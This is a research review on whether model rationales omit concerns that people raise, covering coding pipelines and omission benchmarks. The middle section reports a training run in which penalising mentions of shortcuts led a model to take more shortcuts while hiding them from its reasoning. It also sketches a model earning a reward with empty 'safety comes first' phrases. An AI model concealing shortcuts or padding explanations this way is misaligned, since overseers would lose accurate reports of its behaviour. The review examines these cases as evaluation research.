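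This produced 12,400 assessments, but few complete explanations. For about 2,000 assessments, transport researchers wrote out the full reasoning connecting the cyclist's factors to the ratings. The team then trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on a mix of full reasoning, factors with ratings, and ratings alone. Finally, they refined the model's explanations using people's feedback on them.

The cyclists, not the experts, decided which factors mattered. If a cyclist picked traffic, the expert had to explain the rating in terms of traffic, even if the expert would have worried more about the width of the lane. This should make the model less likely to leave out what cyclists care about than if it had learned from the experts' own opinions.

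Dai and colleagues report that the trained model predicts ratings competitively and can attribute them to factors. Those results don't show that its explanations cover the factors cyclists name, since the model could predict a low rating exactly and mention only one of several factors behind it. To measure coverage, researchers would need to take cyclists whose answers weren't used in training and calculate what share of the factors they named appears in the model's explanation of the same street. They would also need to know how often different cyclists name the same factors.

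The training data limit what such a test could find. The list made some concerns easier to report than others, and a worry that cyclists rarely typed in would also be rare in the model's training data. The experts also had to add details that the cyclists hadn't given. A cyclist who picked "traffic" might have meant lorries, speed or drivers who pass too close, so an expert who wrote about speed could have put the wrong worry into an otherwise convincing explanation.

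Using experts was sensible because writing full explanations takes effort, which lowers completion rates, and because people may be unable to say what shaped a quick impression of a street. Even so, the model learned to give more complete reasons than the cyclists had.

The model also answers as one of four types of cyclist. The most cautious type made up only 4.9% of the participants, or about 21 people. Safety probably matters a great deal to these cyclists, but the model had few of them to learn from.

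The researchers edited some of the street views, for example to add a bike lane or separate it from cars with bollards, and cyclists rated these versions too. Comparing the versions could help to connect reasons with verdicts. If adding bollards raises the cyclists' safety ratings, it should also raise the model's. If the model describes the bollards as making the street safer but its rating doesn't change, it has learned only how to word the reason.

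### Rewarding a model for mentioning safety

A developer might prefer to reward the model whenever its rationale mentions safety, which is easier than collecting thousands of explanations. Scoring what a model writes can backfire, as an accident at Google shows. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

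Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning no longer visible, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

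If those features are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, the model took about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts by the end (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1). Counting only the terms would have shown a large improvement.

Rewarding mentions of safety could break the link between words and behaviour in a similar way. Suppose a model earns up to 10 points for rating the robot as people do, and 2 more for mentioning safety. It can get the 2 points every time by adding "safety comes first" to its rationale, even when the kitchen is empty, without changing any ratings. Coders would then record a mention rate of 100%, but the model would still give a 4 to the robot carrying a hot pan past a child.

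Leaving the rationale unscored may not keep it honest, either. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that rewards can encourage motivated reasoning even when they don't directly evaluate the reasoning.

The comparison with Google's accident is weak in several ways. The penalty discouraged the model from mentioning something it was doing, whereas a reward for mentioning safety would encourage it to claim a concern that might not have affected its rating. An empty mention of safety is usually less harmful than a hidden shortcut, because a designer who reads about a risk to the child can check the picture for it, but can't check a shortcut the model never mentions. Still, a designer who sees empty warnings on every picture will soon stop reading them.

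Google's model could also earn a reward by using a shortcut, but it risked a penalty if it wrote about doing so. A model that rates the robot has no similar incentive to leave out the child, unless the ratings it learns to match also fail to take the child into account. Google's penalty also applied to the reasoning a model writes while it works, whereas a rationale is an explanation meant for a reader. Google's figures come from one small run, so they are better evidence that this kind of failure can happen than of how large it would be elsewhere.

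A more careful reward would use pairs of pictures, one with the child and one without. The model would earn the extra points only if it mentioned a burn risk to the child for the first picture but not the second, and if its two ratings differed by about as much as people's do. This would cost more, because people would have to rate both versions, but a stock phrase about safety would no longer earn points. The model could still learn to look for children near hot pans just to earn the points, but it would then at least detect the child and lower its rating.

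## Whether models can find omissions

Jang and colleagues used a model to code their 17,998 rationales, probably because coding by hand is slow. A person who spent a minute on each would need 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks, and adding a second coder would double the total hours.

Models are fairly good at marking the concerns that a text mentions, but they do much worse when asked whether a text is missing any. A coder can do the first task by finding words that express a concern, but has no such words to find when the concern is missing.

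### Marking the concerns a text mentions

To check Claude Opus 5.5's coding, Jang and colleagues had one person code 150 of the rationales, 25 from each combination of model and robot pair, without seeing Claude's labels.

| Topic | Times the person used it | Times Claude used it | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision or a blocked path | 70 | 71 | 0.83 |
| Threat or unfamiliarity | 100 | 104 | 0.82 |
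| Openness, visibility or lighting | 20 | 23 | 0.81 |
| Surveillance, company or protection | 33 | 29 | 0.92 |
| The robot's function, or trust in technology | 0 | 5 | None given |

Overall kappa was 0.87, and the four common topics all pass even the stricter of the usual thresholds. The high overall kappa hides disagreement on the rare topic, which Claude assigned to 5 of the 150 rationales and the human coder assigned to none. Jang and colleagues treat the kappa for this topic as undefined, but the usual formula gives 0, because the two coders agreed on 145 rationales, exactly as many as expected by chance. If Claude used the label at the same rate throughout, it gave it to about 600 rationales, and the human coder might have given it to none of them.

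The person also worked from the same five topics as Claude, so their agreement can't show that the list was complete.

Claude coded only text that models had written. A researcher comparing people with models should check the coder on both kinds of text, because it may understand polished sentences better than notes like "kid right there!". If it caught 95% of the mentions of burns in the models' rationales but only 70% of those in people's notes, a real omission by the models would look smaller than it is.

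Pandey and Jajoo (2026) use a more elaborate pipeline in their market research paper, *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*. They asked 94 women in India to rate three sunscreen ideas and explain each rating. The researchers then merged the recurring reasons in these 282 explanations into seven, including price, trust in the evidence and safety. Each reason gets +1 if it favours buying, −1 if it counts against buying and 0 if it plays no part.

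A small model, GPT-5.4 mini, coded every explanation. A larger model, GPT-5.5, then recoded the explanations where mistakes seemed most likely, such as those with no reasons marked, those with many, and those where the small model disagreed with a simpler text-matching method. The larger model's codes replaced the originals. Neither model saw the ratings.

The plus and minus signs would help in the kitchen example. "The child could touch the pan" and "the pan is safely out of the child's reach" are both about the risk of burns, so a mention rate counts them equally, but the first is a warning and the second is a reassurance. If people mostly warn and a model mostly reassures, the signs would show that difference.

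Pandey and Jajoo also told the coders not to mark a reason just because the product description contained it. In the kitchen example, this rule would stop a coder from marking burns just because the prompt says the pan is hot. Such mistakes are a real risk, because the models that Pandey and Jajoo asked to predict people's reasons often repeated the product description.

The codes from people's explanations substantially improved predictions of how likely each person was to buy. This is some evidence that the coding captured real information, although people wrote their explanations after giving their ratings and may have been justifying those ratings. A second model cannot replace a human check, because two models can make the same mistake.

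Models are less dependable when they invent the categories themselves. In *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations*, Markelius, Dogan and colleagues (2026) used interviews with 31 disabled students who had tried a robot and a voice assistant as sources of support. A researcher with expertise in disability grouped the students' remarks into themes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the same from the transcripts. Agreement between the two was 0.231, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means agreement no better than chance. No second person grouped the remarks, so it's hard to say whether two people would have agreed more.

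One student worried that robots might have hidden viewpoints "like sexism, racism, and ableism". The researcher coded this as "Concern over ableism and other biases". Claude wrote "Concern about AI bias and discrimination", which replaces "ableism" (prejudice against disabled people) with general terms. The researcher's code also left out sexism and racism, but it kept ableism, which mattered most in a study of disabled students.

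An automatic similarity measure ranked these two codes among the three closest matches in the study, but Markelius and colleagues judged that Claude's version had a high risk of marginalising the student. Only one author did the rating, and only six remarks were examined this way, so the example can't show how often this happens.

The same problem could hide the omission in the kitchen example if a model coded both remarks about burns and remarks about a dry floor as "safety concern". A fixed codebook with a separate entry for burns prevents this.

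### Finding what someone has removed

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of whether models notice omissions, makes the task easier by showing them a complete document alongside a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted. The models had to identify the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code.

They scored the answers with F1, which combines recall (the share of missing lines that the model listed) with precision (the share of listed lines that really were missing):

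F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A model that copied out the whole original text would score about 18 out of 100, because its recall would be perfect but its precision only about 0.1. The best of the models originally tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on, averaged 71.2. It scored 95.4 on numbers and 87.3 on poems, but only 30.9 on code.

Models found added lines much more easily than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems, three models scored nearly 99.5. On poems with missing lines, the same three scored 73.5, 32.8 and 30.2. Part of the difference may come from the choice of insertions, because a line from Harry Potter stands out in a poem more than another line of verse would.

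Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism most current models use to read. Each piece of text a model has read gets a marker, called a key. At each point, the model searches these keys and draws on the pieces whose keys match the search. A deleted line has no key in the edited copy, so the search can't match it. When the researchers put a placeholder wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average.

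This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The placeholders also showed how many lines were missing and where, which would help any reader, however it works. And the missing lines did have keys in the original document, so a model could in principle look for each line of the original in the copy.

Newer models have closed much of the gap, but not in every domain. Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues (2026), in *Croissant Tasks*, reran the test with Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored about 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers but 23 to 45 on code. More reasoning doesn't always help. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Uncanny Valley*, removed lines from legal contracts and found that thinking mode consistently improved GPT-5.2's scores but usually made no difference to Gemini 3.0 Flash's.

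Models still often fail to detect missing parts in pictures. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine recent models on 452 images from which an essential part of an object had been edited out, asking directly whether the part was visible. The models were right 94.2–99.8% of the time on the original images, but detected the absence only 39.6–70.1% of the time on the edited ones. When they were wrong about an edited image, they more often answered that the part was clearly visible than that it was hard to see. For 73 of the edited images, none of the nine models detected the absence.

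This matters for the test in which researchers edit the child out of the kitchen picture and ask whether a child is near the pan. A "yes" may reflect what the model expects to see. This is probably less of a problem for the child than for a missing essential part, because many kitchens have no child in them.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

AbsenceBench gives the model the complete original text, and any difference in wording counts as an omission. Real omissions are usually harder to find because the model has to compare meaning, not just wording. For example, AI scribes listen to medical consultations and draft the doctor's notes. In three published audits, human reviewers found that omissions made up 54–86% of the errors in such notes.

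In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether model judges can find omissions. Fox, the lead author, is affiliated with Composo, a company whose own judge was among those tested. That judge did badly on omissions, so the main finding doesn't make the company look good, though it might still profit from selling a remedy.

The researchers built 500 pairs of notes. They had a model list the facts in each transcript, then repaired a note until it recorded those facts. They paired each repaired note with a copy in which they had removed one fact (298 pairs) or added or altered something (202 pairs). Because clinical notes repeat facts, 44% of attempts to delete every trace of one failed.

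Their main measure is how often a judge gives the flawed note a lower score than its intact twin, with ties counting as half:

discrimination = (pairs ordered correctly + ½ × ties) / all pairs.

The researchers tried eight versions of the judge, which differed in whether it checked only for unsupported statements or also for missing information, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times. Random guessing would score 0.5. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

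In actual use, a judge sees only one note and must decide whether to flag an omission without the intact version for comparison. The table compares two of the eight judges with two methods that first list the facts and then check for each one.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes-or-no verdict, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
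| List and check, in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check, in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The yes-or-no judge finds the most omissions, but it also flags almost a third of the intact notes. Rewording the prompt, asking repeatedly and using software to search for a better prompt mostly made a judge stricter or more lenient without making it better at telling intact notes from those with omissions.

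### Listing the facts, then checking each one

Fox and colleagues think judges miss omissions because there is no text to point to. They propose replacing the open question "Is anything missing?" with many closed ones, such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?"

In the multi-step version, one model call lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second removes weak or duplicate facts and grades how serious each omission would be. A third checks whether each fact is in the note, and the system flags the note if a critical fact is missing. The one-prompt version gives a model the same basic procedure, with time to reason, and flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10. It costs about a tenth as much but returns only a score, whereas the multi-step version names the missing fact.

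Both methods miss most omissions. If one note in ten had an omission of this kind, about half of the longer version's flags would be correct, compared with about 40% of the single prompt's. People may not do much better. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, roughly the same share as for other errors.

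A further experiment tested how much the list and the closed questions each contributed. An ordinary judge scored 0.570 for discrimination on a set of omissions that the researchers had held back. With the list, but still giving one overall score, it reached 0.634. Asking about each fact separately, with a similar list, gave 0.786. The list therefore accounts for roughly a third of the improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest. Extra reasoning time alone raised the ordinary judge's score to 0.670, still below the 0.786 from separate questions.

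Averaging the separate verdicts into one score loses much of the benefit. Intact notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. In the held-back set, using the average score caught 7.6% of the omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, while using the same verdicts to flag any absent critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

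The test may favour the remedy, because the researchers built their notes in the same way, by listing facts and checking for them. Two results make this less worrying. A cruder list-and-check method, with its own prompts and a different model to extract the facts, reached 0.801 on the same held-back pairs. A physician agreed with the longer version over the best ordinary judge on all ten notes where the two disagreed. The physician was one of the authors but didn't know which judge had given which verdict.

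The rates in the table don't carry over to real notes. In a test on 261 notes from commercial scribes, the longer version flagged 22.4% of the notes with no known omission, and the single prompt flagged 44.2%, though some of these notes may have contained undiscovered omissions. With a threshold reset for real notes, the single prompt caught 32.2% of notes with an omission, at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%.

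### The same method in the kitchen

In the example of the robot with the hot pan, suppose 20 parents have judged the 50 pictures and researchers have coded their reasons by hand. The concerns the parents raised become the list, each with a definition from the codebook. For each rationale and each concern, a model then answers yes or no to whether the rationale mentions the concern, and quotes the words that support a "yes".

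Suppose a rationale reads "The robot is helpful, keeps the counter tidy and steps around the wet patch." The checks might come out like this:

| Concern | Does the rationale mention it? | Supporting words |
|---|---|---|
| Burns | No | None |
| Slips | Yes | "steps around the wet patch" |
| Tidiness | Yes | "keeps the counter tidy" |
| Blocking someone's way | No | None |

A model asked whether this rationale leaves out anything important might well say no, since the rationale reads like a sensible explanation and even mentions one danger, the wet patch. Mentioning the wet patch wouldn't pass a check specifically for burns. Researchers should report the result for each concern separately, because a rationale that covers nine concerns out of ten would score well on average even if it left out the child. Averaging worked badly with the clinical notes for the same reason.

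These checks should be easier than the clinical ones, because a rationale is a few sentences long and the list might have ten entries, whereas each clinical note needed about 38 checks. Jang and colleagues' agreement figures also suggest that models can recognise a defined concern in a short text. But the clinical results don't directly estimate how often a model would miss a mention of burns, so researchers still need to compare the model's answers with a person's.

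They can then allow for its mistakes. Let p be the true mention rate, s the share of real mentions that the model catches and f the share of other rationales in which it wrongly reports a mention. Then

observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p), so p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f).

Suppose s is 90% and f is 3%. If people actually mention burns in 70% of their rationales and the model never does, the coder will report 64% for people and 3% for the model. The omission is still obvious, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the model sometimes mentions burns. If s and f differ between people's rationales and the model's, each set needs its own correction.

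When a concern is rare, a person can remove the false alarms by reading every rationale that the coder marked "yes". With 9,000 rationales and a false-alarm rate of 3%, the person would read about 270, which takes less than five hours at a minute each. The person should also read a random sample of those marked "no". If no rationale in a sample of 300 mentions burns, the coder has probably missed them in at most about 1% of that group, which could still be nearly 90 rationales.

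### Why the list must come from people

A model can check a clinical note for omissions by extracting facts from the transcript, such as an allergy the patient mentioned, and looking for them in the note. A photograph of a kitchen might show a child, a pan, a wet patch and a wall calendar, but it doesn't show which of these would worry people.

A judge that lacks the right material can't make up for it by being more capable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three judges look for claims that a source document didn't support. Their accuracy was 0.57 to 0.59 without the source, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. The most expensive judge without the source did worse than the cheapest with it. Likewise, a more capable coder can't make up for not having seen the picture.

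One good human rationale can't adequately replace the list. When Kumar and colleagues gave judges a correct summary of a news article alongside the article, the judges lost 82% of the precision they had gained from having the article. An article can have many acceptable summaries, and a judge shown only one may treat harmless differences from it as errors. Two parents can also give different but equally good reasons, so the list should draw on the whole reference group.

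A list written by a model could lack an entry for burns, just as a codebook built only from model texts could. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models are much better at deciding whether an item belongs on a list than at producing the whole list. When the researchers planted errors in lists and asked models to review them, the models caught 71–86% of the items that didn't belong but only 10–15% of the missing ones.

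Those models answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 had time to reason, it almost closed the gap between judging and listing for lists defined by a simple rule, such as words with more than eight letters, but no such rule defines what matters in a kitchen.

Even with a transcript, models can disagree about which omissions matter. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the seriousness of missing facts without written guidance, the models' agreement was low (a kappa of 0.18). A different pair of models, given a written rubric, reached 0.66. When the system also flagged notes for missing less serious facts, it caught 59.0% of the omissions but flagged 35.7% of the intact notes, because good notes leave out minor details. A kitchen list with every conceivable hazard would likewise make every rationale look negligent.

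Models can still help draft the list. When Zhu and Lazar asked models for the points a good moral analysis should cover, the models produced most of the philosophers' points and many others. A model might suggest that the robot could startle the child, a point none of the parents had written down. The researchers can ask the parents about it, but they should count it as a concern the parents stress only if the parents say it is one.
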